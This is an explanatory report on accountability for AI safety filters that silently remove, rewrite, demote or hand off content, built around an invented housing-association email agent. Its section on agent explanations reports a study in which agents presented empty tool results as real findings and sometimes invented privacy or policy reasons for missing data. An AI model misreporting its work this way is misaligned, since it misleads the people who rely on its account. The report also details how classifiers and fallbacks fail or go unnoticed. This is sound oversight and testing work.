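# Accountability for content that AI systems filter out without notice

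## What it means for an AI system to filter content silently

Silent filtering is the automatic removal, alteration or downgrading of content without telling the person who loses something as a result. Email services, search engines and social-media platforms have filtered this way for years. AI systems that read, search, write and act on people's behalf now do it too. They may filter a question, a web page, a passage of an answer, or a letter from someone who does not know that an AI system will read it.

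Most such systems are pipelines, which are chains of automated steps (document retrieval, language model calls, tool use, filters) that turn an input into an answer or an action. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as search, email or code. A safety filter inspects content and may block, remove, rewrite or redirect it. The filter can be a simple list of forbidden words or a classifier, which is a model trained to score each text for signs of danger.

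Filters can operate at almost any stage of a pipeline. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails software, lists five places: the user's input, the retrieved documents, the course of the dialogue, the calls to tools and their results, and the model's output. Input and output filters are the most common, and users are most likely to notice them because they typed the input and are waiting for the output. Filters on retrieved documents or incoming mail act on material that someone else wrote and the user has never seen.

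### An invented example: the housing association

In this invented example, a housing association receives 20,000 emails a month from its tenants. An AI agent reads them, books repairs, answers routine questions and passes urgent matters to a housing officer. Anyone can write to the address, so the association has put a safety filter in front of the agent. The filter removes violent content and suspected prompt injections, which are emails containing instructions meant to make the agent leak data or misuse its tools.

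A tenant writes to report threats from a neighbour and quotes them word for word. The filter classifies the email as violent content and removes it before the agent sees it, so no housing officer learns of the threats. The tenant has a copy in the sent folder and no error message, and assumes the association is dealing with the matter.

Every component here worked roughly as its makers intended. The mail server delivered the message, the filter correctly detected violent language in the text, and the agent handled everything that reached it.

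### Five things a filter can do

A filter can act on content in five ways:

- Block: the filter stops the whole request or the whole answer, and the task ends there.
- Drop and continue: the filter takes out one item, such as an email or a search result, and the pipeline carries on with the rest.
- Rewrite: the filter changes the content and passes on the changed version, for example with names or account numbers masked.
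- Demote: the filter leaves the item available but lowers its rank, so that a person or a model that reads only the top results seldom reaches it.
- Hand over: the filter sends the flagged request to another, usually less capable, model. Engineers call this a fallback.

One piece of software may filter content in more than one way. In NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, a filter on retrieved documents can reject or alter a passage, and an output filter can reject or edit an answer.

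How easily anyone notices filtering depends on the traces each action leaves. *An end to shadow banning?* (Leerssen, 2023), a legal analysis of hidden moderation on platforms, separates the policy question of whether a platform discloses a sanction from the design question of whether the user can detect it anyway. Users tend to notice a removed post even when the platform tries to hide the removal, because all views and replies stop and a friend can check whether the post is there. Demotion is harder to notice because the post still gets some views, and views vary for many other reasons.

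In a pipeline, a block is the easiest filtering action to notice because the answer fails to arrive, but only the person waiting for the answer can notice it. Poorly written software can hide the block even from that person. According to *Refusals and fallback*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, a request that a safety classifier declines produces a normal, successful response with "refusal" as the stated reason for stopping. If the refusal comes before any output, the content is empty, and a program that checks only for errors could treat the empty response as a finished answer.

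When a system drops one item and continues, the output still looks complete. A summary of nineteen emails reads much like a summary of twenty. Rewriting is also invisible unless the filter marks the gap or the reader can compare the result with the original. Demotion is hard to establish even for someone who suspects it, because a document has no fixed place in the results.

When a provider hands a request from one model to another, the only trace is what the provider chooses to supply. Anthropic names the answering model in every response and, in fallback responses, inserts a marker where one model takes over from another. For about an hour afterwards, later turns in the conversation may go straight to the second model without a new marker, though the model's name and the usage record still show the switch. These signals go to the software that made the request, so a person sees them only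 if someone has written code to display them. A provider can also weaken an answer without a handover or a marker, as Anthropic did with some requests to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fortune (2026) described the design, which Anthropic abandoned within days.

Four of the five actions leave no visible trace unless someone builds one in. Filtering is silent if the affected person receives no notice of it, even if it leaves a trace that a persistent person could use to work out what happened. A notice is a message that the system filtered content, whether or not it includes the reason.

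### The parties, and the one who is missing

The provider is the company that supplies the model and its built-in filters. The operator is the organisation that builds or runs a pipeline with that model, here the housing association. The user is the person who gives the agent its work or receives its results, here the housing officer. The tenant is a third party whose email, page or document the agent reads, but who does not use the agent. An affected person is anyone who loses something because of the filtering, which can be the officer as well as the tenant.

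The provider and the operator may both filter the same message. The provider knows how its classifier works but little about housing, while the operator knows that tenants write about threats but may know nothing about how the classifier scores them. The effect of a flag also depends on the choices both make. Anthropic explains in its help pages that its own applications switch models automatically after a flagged request, while customers who call the model from their own software must set this up themselves. The same flag can therefore lead to an answer from a weaker model in one product and no answer in another.

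The third party usually has no way to learn of this. A social network can notify users through their accounts, but the tenant has no account with the agent, cannot see its results, and has neither signed a contract with the provider nor agreed to any terms about filtering. The tenant can at least telephone the association, since they have a tenancy agreement with it. Someone whose web page an agent skipped during a search has no such relationship with anyone in the pipeline, and will probably never know that the agent encountered the page.

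Email is the nearest precedent for telling a stranger that a machine has discarded something. Klensin's 2008 standard for email transfer is based on the expectation that mail is either delivered or returned. A server that accepts a message takes responsibility for it and must notify the sender if delivery fails. The standard notes that operators do drop mail silently in practice, but calls this "extremely dangerous". It would reserve silent dropping for cases of very high confidence that a message is seriously fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate. However, the default for messages with hostile content is to send no notice.

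Those two rules are compatible as long as the classification is right. When it is wrong, an honest sender is treated like an attacker and is not notified. Even the standard doesn't protect the tenant's email, because the mail server did deliver it. The filter acts after delivery, inside the association's own pipeline, where the rules of email transfer no longer apply.

### Two kinds of error, two ways of counting them

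A false positive is acceptable content that a filter wrongly acts on, such as the tenant's report. A false negative is harmful content that the filter wrongly lets through, such as an attack email that reaches the agent. What counts as acceptable depends on the system's purpose. A housing association needs to receive the neighbour's threat when the tenant quotes it as evidence.

The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable content that the filter wrongly acts on, such as the share of honest emails it removes. Precision is the share of the filter's interventions that were right, such as the share of removed emails that deserved removal. People easily confuse the two, but a filter with a very low false-positive rate may still be wrong in most of its interventions if real attacks are rare.

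Providers expect false positives. Anthropic warns developers that harmless cybersecurity work can trigger the filter for cyber attacks, and that beneficial life-science work can trigger the filter for biological harm. When a filter acts silently, these errors are harder to find than false negatives. If an attack gets through, somebody may investigate the damage, but the tenant who does not know about the filter has no reason to complain about it.

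### Accountability as four abilities

Accountability for a filtering decision consists of being able to find out that the system made it, learn why, have it checked, and have it put right. An appeal is a request to have a decision reconsidered. Redress is whatever puts a wrong decision right, such as restoring the content, running the task again, or paying a refund or compensation.

The order matters, because an affected person who lacks the first ability can hardly use the others. Leerssen distinguishes unexplained sanctions, which are difficult to contest with reasons, from secret ones, which leave people with practically no way to resist, whether through the courts or through public pressure. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, provides separate safeguards. Article 17 requires a platform to send the affected uploader a statement of the measure and the reasons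 for it, Article 20 adds an internal complaints procedure, and Article 21 provides a route to dispute settlement outside the company.

A change at YouTube illustrates how much depends on creators knowing that a decision has been made about their content. The platform can "demonetise" a video, cutting off its advertising revenue. Its payment statements used to give no breakdown by video, so creators usually could not tell whether this had happened to them. In 2018 YouTube began to show the status of each video. Leerssen, drawing on research by Robyn Caplan and Tarleton Gillespie, describes vigorous criticism afterwards from creators who saw inconsistency and discrimination in the decisions. The criticism does not prove them right, but they could not have criticised the decisions in this way while they were invisible.

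Checking a decision is different from putting it right. If the association finds the tenant's email after three weeks and restores it, the check has succeeded, but the tenant has still spent three weeks living next door to the neighbour without help. The tenant also doesn't have to exercise every ability personally. An officer who regularly reads a sample of removed emails could find the mistake and act on it before the tenant suspected anything.

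The definition of an affected person includes the sender of a real attack, who also loses something when the filter works. Notifying that sender may help them succeed next time. Leerssen takes this argument for secrecy seriously in the case of commercial spammers, but warns that platforms have reputational reasons to exaggerate it.

### Shadowbanning and the evidence from social media

Social media is the main source of evidence on silent filtering because platforms have long done it at great scale and researchers can find the people affected. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and al-Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI flagged 99 percent before any human saw it. The digital-rights organisation EFF wrote in 2026 that automated moderation has since become the norm. EFF credits it with sparing human moderators some very distressing work, but also cites a 2020 warning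 from Human Rights Watch that nobody can know how much potential evidence of serious crimes is disappearing unnoticed.

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. Its review of earlier work notes that platforms typically make borderline posts less visible without telling the author or the viewer. Similarly, at the housing association, neither the tenant nor the officer knows that an email is missing.

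Other findings from platforms apply less well to a tenant. In a survey cited by *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026), 44 percent of users who diagnosed their own shadowban relied on a drop in engagement, and 42 percent looked for their posts from a second account. A tenant has no view count to watch and cannot use a second account to look into the association's inbox. The platform evidence is also limited because much of it records what users believe about hidden restrictions, which platforms deny and users cannot easily check.

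The word for such restrictions is disputed. Shadowbanning means hiding a user's posts on a platform, or reducing their reach, without telling the user. *Shadowbanning* (2024), an overview for information-systems researchers, dates the term to 2001 and says it first described forum moderators hiding someone's posts from everyone except their author. The overview distinguishes four present-day types. A ghost ban is this original practice. A search ban removes an account or a post from the platform's search results, and a search suggestion ban removes an account from the names that appear while someone types a query. Downtiering moves content down the ranking or puts it behind an extra click.

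Platforms prefer the narrow, original meaning of "shadow ban", which covers only the ghost ban. In 2018, after US conservatives complained that prominent Republicans were missing from Twitter's search suggestions, the company said "We do not shadow ban". Its statement, which the blog mjtsai quoted in *Twitter and Shadow Banning* (2018), defined the practice as making content undiscoverable to everyone except its author. Twitter conceded in the same statement that users might have to do "more work" to find some tweets. Under the narrow definition, the denial could be true even if Twitter used the other three types. Users and most researchers mean all four, and Leerssen quotes a typical academic definition: "a wide range of techniques that artificially limit the visibility" of chosen users or posts.

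The wider meaning is more useful to anyone designing a filter, because the person affected is equally unaware in every case. The Digital Services Act has much the same effect. Leerssen points out that the Act's preamble uses "shadow banning" only in the narrow sense but counts demotion as a restriction of visibility, so the duty to give reasons applies to both.

It is harder to agree on when a low rank counts as filtering, because every ranking puts some items low and a platform can always reply that a post sank because few people wanted it. Leerssen looks at how the platform produced the rank. A system first scores items for relevance, largely from engagement, and a demotion is a later adjustment to that score. The same distinction applies to an agent's search tool. A page has been filtered if it scored third for relevance and a safety filter then lowered it to fortieth, but not if it ranks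 fortieth because it has little to do with the query. If the agent reads only the first ten results, the demotion has the same effect as removal.

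## Finding every point where content is removed or changed

An operator can set rules only for the filters it knows about. The housing association installed one filter itself, but its email host probably runs a spam filter, its model provider runs its own classifiers, and any outside service the agent calls may filter too. An operator can find these filters by making an inventory, which involves following one item from its source to its outcome and writing down every component that could remove or change it on the way.

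The tenant's email about the threats is a good item to follow because it is legitimate but looks dangerous. For each component, the inventory records what is lost if it acts, who could notice, and what signal the software returns. "Unknown" is an acceptable entry, since the operator then knows what to ask its suppliers.

A list of places to look helps prevent omissions. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), a filtering framework from Oracle, places checks on user input, tool registration, tool calls, tool results, messages between agents, and final responses. Microsoft's Foundry platform offers checks on user input, tool calls, tool responses and output. The two tool checks exist only for agents, so an operator that turns a chatbot into an agent has new places to look.

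Two features of the Oracle framework are easy to miss in an inventory. One of its decisions, called reflection, lets an event through but warns the agent so that it can change course. No content is removed, but the agent may act differently from how it had planned. The framework also allows for "opaque" agents, which are outside services that reveal only their inputs and outputs. An operator cannot list the filters inside such a service and can only compare its inputs with its outputs.

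### The stages, from training data to model switching

**Training data.** The earliest filtering happens before the pipeline exists, when developers remove examples from a model's training data and the model doesn't learn from them. The finished model shows no sign of the removal, so only the developer could notice it, for instance by training a second model on the full data. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses one small guard model both to filter an agent's training examples and to audit a running agent before it delivers its final answer. Using the same model for both saves work, but it could also repeat a mistake. If the guard model wrongly treats quoted threats as dangerous, the agent trains on few of them, and the audit may then block the answers it does give about them.

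**Input checks.** When a check blocks a request at this stage, the person who made it gets no answer, and is well placed to notice if the operator's software passes the signal on. Which checks apply to a text can depend on how a programmer has formatted it. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, which describes the Azure OpenAI service at the time of GPT-4o, lists checks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on the latest user message. For text that the programmer has tagged as a document, it lists only an optional check for hidden instructions. A violence filter would therefore check the tenant's email if the association's programmer pasted it into the user message, but might not if the programmer tagged it as a document.

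Filters on retrieved pages and messages often drop an item and continue. The author of the page or message loses a reader, and neither the author nor the user can easily tell. If the filter returns the number of items it removed along with the shortened list, the next component can report the removal, but the list alone gives no signal. Sometimes a flagged document stops the entire task. In *Responses API with Deep Research with MCP Tool*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer described research runs that ended as "incomplete" because of a content filter. A tool had fetched files for the model to read, and the developer considered them harmless.

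**Tool calls.** When an agent tries to use a tool, a filter may block the call before it reaches the tool. The user gets no result, and the tool's owner can't see that a customer's request was blocked. This happened to developers who had connected their services to ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to outside tools. In the forum thread *ChatGPT App MCP tool calls blocked by OpenAI safety checks*, one developer described a blocked search for flights from Frankfurt and Düsseldorf to Ibiza and Mallorca. ChatGPT returned a message that OpenAI's safety checks had blocked the call, but the developer's server had no record of a request. Another developer found that an identical call to read a file failed, later succeeded, and then failed again. A reply in the thread, apparently from OpenAI, acknowledged the issues and said tuning was under way. The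 thread doesn't establish why the checks fired, but it shows that an owner can't find such blocks by searching only the server's logs.

Checks on tool calls also prevent harm. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested their own product on 400 tool-call scenarios with each of four models. When the product checked each call before execution and let the agent revise its plan, unsafe actions fell from 10.6 to 7.1 percent, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before.

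**Rewriting loops.** Some systems score an answer, have a model rewrite it if the score is too low, and score it again. The reader loses the original wording and perhaps some of the content, and cannot notice without seeing both versions. Verma and colleagues put 426 low-scoring answers through such a loop. A separate, safety-tuned model brought 96.9 percent of them above the threshold, compared with 49.1 percent when the system discarded the answer and tried again. But average usefulness, which another model rated on a five-point scale, fell from 4.70 to 3.65. When the original model repaired its own answers using the feedback, usefulness did not fall, but only 60.3 percent passed on all eight measures, and some of the rest got worse. The software keeps a history of the versions, so an operator can find such cases.

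**Output checks** withhold an answer that a model has already written, or cut it off partway. The user may notice a missing answer or a sentence that stops in the middle, but an automated process that collects thousands of answers may not detect either. The same researchers received empty or malformed responses from GPT-5.2 to their questions on code generation and customer support. They attribute this to filtering by the provider's interface, and they had to leave both subjects out of that model's results.

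**Model switching.** The user receives a complete answer, but from a different model. The user loses quality, which is hard to judge without an answer from the first model to compare. Only the provider can signal that the switch happened.

### Anthropic's refusal and fallback signals

When a safety classifier declines a request, the normal-looking response carries the web's success code, HTTP 200. A field called `stop_reason` contains the word "refusal", and a second field, `stop_details`, gives a category and a short explanation. Anthropic names five categories:

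- `cyber`: possible help with cyber attacks
- `bio`: possible help with biological harm
- `frontier_llm`: possible help in developing competing AI models
- `reasoning_extraction`: requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning in its answer
- `general_harms`: other areas of the usage policy

The category can also be null (empty). Anthropic calls this a normal and permanent value for a refusal that fits no named category. A program that detects refusals by looking for a category will miss these cases, so it should check `stop_reason` instead.

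A program that checks neither will pass on the empty text. The next step might file an empty summary under the tenant's name, and the association's monitoring would show a successful request. In batch processing, where a customer submits many requests at once and collects the results later, a refused item comes back with the result type "succeeded".

A refusal can also come after the model has begun to answer. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text. If the program has already saved it, a summary of three urgent emails could remain in the files as if it covered the whole day's email.

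The text that causes the refusal does not have to come from the user. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, connected services, web search results and files. A housing officer who types "summarise today's emails" could get a refusal because of one sentence in a tenant's email. None of the documented fields identifies the passage responsible, so the officer would not know which email to open. The passage may also stay in the conversation and trigger the filter again if the officer returns to the first model.

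An operator can avoid many refusals by setting up a fallback, either naming up to three other models or letting Anthropic choose one by refusal category. After a handover, the marker block in the response lists the model that declined, the model that took over and the refusal category. A separate list, `usage.iterations`, records every attempt.

Counting markers alone can miss affected answers, because later turns that go straight to the second model carry no new marker. If the second model writes ten answers in a row, a program that counts markers may report only one. The reliable signs are the name of the answering model and a `fallback_message` entry in the list of attempts, with no entry for the model the operator requested.

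Fallback settings can also fail to apply where an operator expects them to. They do not carry over to model calls that a tool makes while it runs, so an agent's helpers need their own settings. If the second model has reached its usage limit, the system skips the handover and returns the original refusal, so the same email could get an answer at night and none on a busy morning. Ordinary error monitoring would not detect refusals or fallback answers. Anthropic advises operators to count the two separately and to raise an alert when a gap opens between the counts.

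Software that sits between the provider and the operator can change these signals again. Inspect, a model-testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports an Anthropic refusal as `content_filter`. By default, Inspect then scores the task, typically at zero, and UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that this looks the same as a real failure to do the task. Testers can set Inspect to raise an error instead, but some agent software catches every error and carries on. According to UK AISI, the interface does not report why the first model declined once another has answered, but Anthropic's documentation now lists the category in the marker. An operator that relies on this field should check a real response.

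### How other providers report a block

Google signals a block in one of two ways, depending on which of its services the operator uses. The interface described in *Safety settings* returns an HTTP 400 error for a blocked request or answer, with a short code for the reason, such as `safety` or `jailbreak`. The Google Cloud interface described in *Safety and content filters* returns a response without content, and the program must read another field to find out why. A developer who moves a pipeline from the first service to the second could lose every warning, even if the filters stay the same.

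OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error with the code `cyber_policy`, which can arrive partway through a streamed answer. The table compares these signals with those of Anthropic and Microsoft. Its last column refers to a program that looks only for errors.

| Interface | Filter blocks the request | Filter blocks the answer | Does the program notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude API | Success code, stop reason "refusal" | The same, sometimes with partial text | No |
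| Google, Gemini Interactions API | Error 400 with a reason | Error 400 with a reason | Yes |
| Google Cloud, Gemini API | Response with a block reason | Response with a finish reason and no content | No |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | Error 400 | Success code, finish reason `content_filter` | Only for requests |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity checks | Error `cyber_policy` | The same error, possibly partway through | Yes, if it also checks for errors during the answer |

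The entry for Azure is based on the older documentation, but the first half of the entry was still accurate in May 2026. Rota (2026) complained that harmless requests were being blocked, and a Microsoft support moderator confirmed in reply that the service checks each request before the model answers and that a blocked request returns error code 400.

Even a clear error may not give a specific reason. Google Cloud has codes for "other" and "unspecified" reasons, and OpenAI uses a single code for all suspicious cybersecurity activity. Turning off adjustable filters also doesn't remove all filtering. The adjustable filters in Google's interface are off by default for recent models, but built-in protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, are always active.

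OpenAI can act on people and organisations as well as on single requests. If an organisation's traffic crosses certain thresholds for suspicious cybersecurity activity, OpenAI may suspend its access to the model. If the organisation sends a separate identifier for each of its users, the suspension may apply to only one of them. Otherwise, all its users may lose access, including people whose requests no filter has flagged. The inventory should therefore list account-level restrictions alongside the filters that act on individual items.

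A delay can also be a sign that an answer is being checked. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes holding back an answer while further checks run. Text begins to appear only if the answer passes. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice about such a check does not by itself mean that the user has broken any rules. In a third-party application, the user may see only a loading symbol unless the operator has written a message for the delay.

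### Why an agent's explanation is not evidence

An audit from July 2026 suggests that asking an agent why something is missing, though the simplest check, can produce an answer that is wrong in either direction. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) built 12 mock business tools that appeared to fetch data such as account balances, contracts and medical records. Each call returned a success code but no usable data: an empty list, a null value, an unfamiliar error code in place of the data, or a record containing only its identifier.

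Four models received 30 ordinary requests under each form of failure, which made 480 runs. In 84 of them the agent got stuck in a loop or made an invalid call, leaving 396 valid runs. A further model sorted the replies into three groups:

- In 43.2 percent, the agent acknowledged that it had failed to retrieve the data.
- In 56.6 percent, it presented the failure as a real result, for example by reporting that no profile existed for a customer.
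- In 0.25 percent, which was a single run, it gave a policy or privacy reason that did not exist.

Singh repeated the experiment with standard safety language in the agent's instructions, telling it to prioritise privacy and not share restricted information. The share of invented reasons rose to 3.95 percent, or 15 of 380 valid runs. Nine of the 15 concerned medical records. Asked for a patient's allergy history, one agent cited "privacy and security protocols", although the tool had returned nothing and no such protocol existed. A human who checked the 16 invented reasons without seeing the model's labels agreed with the labels on 15 of them.

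The exact figures need some caution. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Llama 3, all well behind those available in late 2026. The large group of false results includes replies such as "no transactions found", which is a fair reading when a tool reports success and returns an empty list. The added instructions also mentioned restricted information, so an agent that refused to discuss a medical record was applying a real instruction too broadly. Still, agents explained the same fault differently depending on how the instructions were worded, even though the tools had not changed.

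A filter can create these conditions. If it removes the only email about threats and returns an empty list, the agent cannot tell whether there were no emails or the filter removed one. When a housing officer asks whether any tenant has reported threats, the agent may answer no. Google Cloud states that its output filter gives the model no feedback about a block, so a model on that service may have no information about what happened to its previous answer. Evidence of whether a filter removed something therefore has to come from the filter's signal or from the records of the components on either side of it, not from the agent's account of why the content is missing.

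Singh proposes automatically flagging any reply that contains words like "privacy" or "not authorized" after a tool has returned nothing. In the first experiment, this check raised no false alarms, but it missed the one invented reason because the agent cited the limits of its functions and used none of the listed words.

### Failing open and failing closed

Filters crash and time out like other software. When this happens, a filter that fails open lets content through unchecked, while one that fails closed blocks everything. The inventory should record which each filter does, because an operator may never have chosen. A programmer who writes "if the filter gives an error, continue" has made it fail open, and one who writes "if the filter gives an error, return an empty list" has made it fail closed without notice.

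Microsoft's documentation describes a filter that fails open. If the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes with a success code and a normal finish reason. The only trace is an error entry in the `content_filter_result` field, so a program that does not read this field cannot distinguish checked answers from unchecked ones. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI instead advises the operator to review each proposed tool call before it runs and to refuse the call if the review is unavailable.

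Both recommendations make sense for their purpose. A bad answer from a chatbot does limited damage and a person may catch it, whereas nobody can recall leaked data or easily restore a deleted database. Failing open also gives an attacker a reason to overload the filter. But when a filter fails closed, every acceptable item becomes a false positive until the fault is fixed. If the association's email filter broke on a Friday evening and dropped everything until Monday, it could lose more legitimate messages than it would in a year of ordinary mistakes.

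A third option for incoming mail is to hold messages in a queue and check them once the filter recovers. A report of threats cannot wait all weekend, so the queue needs a time limit after which a person reads the messages. When the agent is sending messages or releasing tenants' data, failing closed and alerting staff is safer.

### Filters that behave differently by route

The same model can have different filters depending on how a request reaches it. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 statements on sensitive subjects to Gemini and ChatGPT in October 2025, once through the public chat page and once through the developer interface. A model used to judge the answers classified 18 percent of each service's chat answers as moderated, compared with 9 percent for Gemini and 13 percent for ChatGPT through the developer interface.

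The direction of this difference is more certain than its size. A separate classifier also found more moderation in chat, but it put the rates at 82 and 58 percent across the two services. The judging models often disagreed with the human reviewers about which of two answers was more heavily moderated. The chat pages may also give the model different background instructions, in which case part of the gap comes from the model's own caution rather than a filter. Either way, an operator can't find out what will happen to difficult emails in the pipeline by trying them on a provider's chat page.

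Content can also go unfiltered when it reaches the model by a different route. In December 2025, Klymok (2025) reported in *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working* setting a filter to block harmful content but being unable to trigger it through an agent. A Microsoft support moderator replied that the filter worked in the test interface but might not apply consistently when an agent called the same model. The operator's settings page would have shown the filter as active throughout.

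Fallbacks also vary by access route. UK AISI notes that Inspect ignores its fallback setting and issues a warning when Claude runs through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, or in batch mode. OpenAI states that the cybersecurity safeguards in its developer interface differ from those in Codex, its coding agent. An inventory therefore needs a separate entry for each route, even if the model and filter names are the same.

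### A test with marked items

Documentation describes how filters are supposed to behave, so the operator tests what they actually do by sending harmless messages through the pipeline, each with a unique mark, and counting how many get through. The mark should look ordinary, like a repair reference number, because a strange string of characters might itself trigger a filter for hidden instructions.

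The association could send 60 emails from outside addresses to its normal inbox, using a test tenancy so the agent doesn't book real repairs. Half would be plain requests about boilers and broken locks. The other half would be equally harmless but resemble what the filters look for, such as emails in which tenants quote threats, describe an injury or forward a suspicious message to ask whether it is genuine. The plain emails would show whether the pipeline loses messages for reasons unrelated to their content.

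Staff then search for each mark at every point where the pipeline keeps a record. In a made-up example, all 30 plain emails reach the housing officer. Of the 30 difficult ones, 29 reach the inbox, so the email host lost one. Only 21 reach the agent, because the association's own filter removed eight. The officer's list shows 20, so one disappeared between the agent and the officer. If the inventory lists no filter there, that loss deserves attention first.

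Counting arrivals finds only complete removals. To detect rewriting, staff compare the text of each message with the original. To detect demotion, they note its position in the search results, and to detect model switching, they check which model answered. They should also check that every loss was reported. If eight emails are missing and the filter has reported six, the other two were lost without notice. Staff have to get all of this from the records, because an agent asked how many marked emails it has read may make up a number.

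Each item should go through the test several times and at different hours, because in the forum thread about blocked tool calls, the same request failed and succeeded within a short time. The test should run on every route and again after any change to a model, a filter or the agent's instructions. It should also run on a schedule, because providers can change a filter without the operator's involvement. In January 2026, an Azure customer reported in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026) that messages the filter had previously blocked as high severity were now passing as low, although the customer had not changed any settings.

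## Measuring how often the filters are wrong

Once the housing association knows where its filters are, it can ask how often each one removes a legitimate email. A supplier might say that a filter removes 95 percent of malicious emails and only 0.5 percent of legitimate ones. Even at those rates, most of the emails the filter removes could be legitimate.

### Why most removals can be mistakes

Suppose that 20 of the association's 20,000 monthly emails are malicious. The filter catches 95 percent of them, or 19, and misses one. It also wrongly removes 0.5 percent of the 19,980 legitimate emails, or about 100. Of the roughly 119 emails it removes each month, 19 are malicious, so its precision is about 16 percent.

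The general formula uses the base rate *b* (the share of all items that are harmful), the catch rate *c* and the false-positive rate *f*:

precision = (*b* × *c*) / (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

For the association, *b* is 0.001, *c* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.005. If a criminal campaign raised the number of malicious emails to 200, the same filter would catch 190 of them and remove about 99 legitimate emails, so its precision would rise to 66 percent. A supplier's precision figure therefore means little to a customer whose mail contains a different share of malicious emails.

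Catching the twentieth malicious email would raise precision only to 17 percent. To reach 90 percent, the association could lose no more than about two legitimate emails a month, a false-positive rate near 0.01 percent.

A filter with low precision can still be useful, because any of the 19 attacks it caught might have made the agent leak tenants' data. The harm it does depends on what happens to the 100 legitimate emails. Staff lose a little time if the emails go to a folder that someone reads the same day, but if the filter deletes them, the tenant's report of threats may be lost.

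### How errors add up over a long task

An agent may pass through dozens of checks in one task, and each check adds a chance of error. Suppose a harmless run involves 50 checks, each with a 0.5 percent chance of wrongly intervening, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all 50 checks leave the run alone is 0.995 to the 50th power, or about 78 percent. The other 22 percent of harmless runs suffer at least one wrong intervention. With 10 checks the share would be about 5 percent, and with 200 it would be about 63 percent.

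Errors are rarely independent in practice. At the opposite extreme, all 50 checks react to the same thing, such as a quoted threat that stays in the agent's working text. Either all of them fire or none do, so only 0.5 percent of runs are affected, but each of those has 50 wrong interventions. The average is the same in both cases, one wrong intervention for every four runs, but shared errors are concentrated in a few runs instead of spread across many. Trying again usually works when errors are independent. It fails when they are shared, and the same tenant may have the same trouble every month.

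*Parallax* (2026) describes a system for checking an agent's actions before they run, and tests it on 50 legitimate actions, such as saving files, installing software and sending email. At the maximum security setting, the system wrongly blocked 18 of them. One classifier accounted for 14 of these errors. Its developers had trained it to recognise hidden instructions in text, and it reacted to the unfamiliar format of ordinary agent actions, with full confidence each time. An agent that writes files all day could run into this error repeatedly.

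In the default configuration, the system sends the troublesome types of action to a slower check that considers the context, and it blocked none of the 50. A test of only 50 actions doesn't show that the error rate is close to zero. When a test of *n* items finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3 divided by *n* (the rule of three, which holds with 95 percent confidence), so the limit for 50 actions is 6 percent. At that rate, an agent would almost never get through 50 independent checks without being blocked.

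Dependence also matters to an operator that tries to reduce mistakes by requiring two filters to agree. If each filter has a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag only one legitimate email in 40,000. If they make the same errors, the second filter removes none of them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared filters that Anthropic built to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two classifiers adapted from language models scored attempted attacks more alike than a classifier and a probe, a simple detector that reads the protected model's internal activity. The comparison covered attacks, so it doesn't show how far mistakes on harmless requests overlap, but it is a reason to combine different kinds of filters.

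### Three rates that are easy to confuse

Published error figures usually express one of three quantities. The housing example gives a very different impression depending on which one the supplier chooses.

| Measure | What it divides | Housing example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate | Emails removed, by all emails | 119 of 20,000, or 0.6% |
| False-positive rate | Legitimate emails removed, by all legitimate emails | 100 of 19,980, or 0.5% |
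| Share of interventions that were wrong | Legitimate emails removed, by all emails removed | 100 of 119, or 84% |

A computer can calculate the trigger rate by counting. The false-positive rate and the share of interventions that were wrong both require someone to judge which emails were legitimate, which may be why trigger rates are easier to find. When harmful content is rare, the false-positive rate cannot be much higher than the trigger rate, because a filter that acts on 0.6 percent of all content cannot wrongly act on much more than 0.6 percent of the acceptable content. But at any given trigger rate, anywhere from none to all of the interventions could be wrong.

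When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that more than 95 percent of early sessions had involved no fallback to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. This means the filters triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but it doesn't show how many of those sessions were harmless. Some fallbacks were plainly mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that one of its journalists triggered a fallback by asking "What is protein?"

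Even careful writers mix up false positive rates and trigger rates. In 2025 Anthropic reported that an earlier generation of its filters had raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and it later described this as an increase in refusals of harmless queries, which are false positives. Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, call the same 0.38 percent the refusal rate on production traffic (requests from real customers), which is a trigger rate. The two rates are nearly equal if almost all traffic is harmless, but readers have to assume that.

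Claude Fable 5.1 was released in September 2026. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic as promising users of its coding tool "around 60% fewer interventions per session" from the cybersecurity filters. Kelly also describes this as 60 percent fewer false positives, which does not follow, because a filter could intervene less often by letting more attacks through.

### Published figures for AI filters

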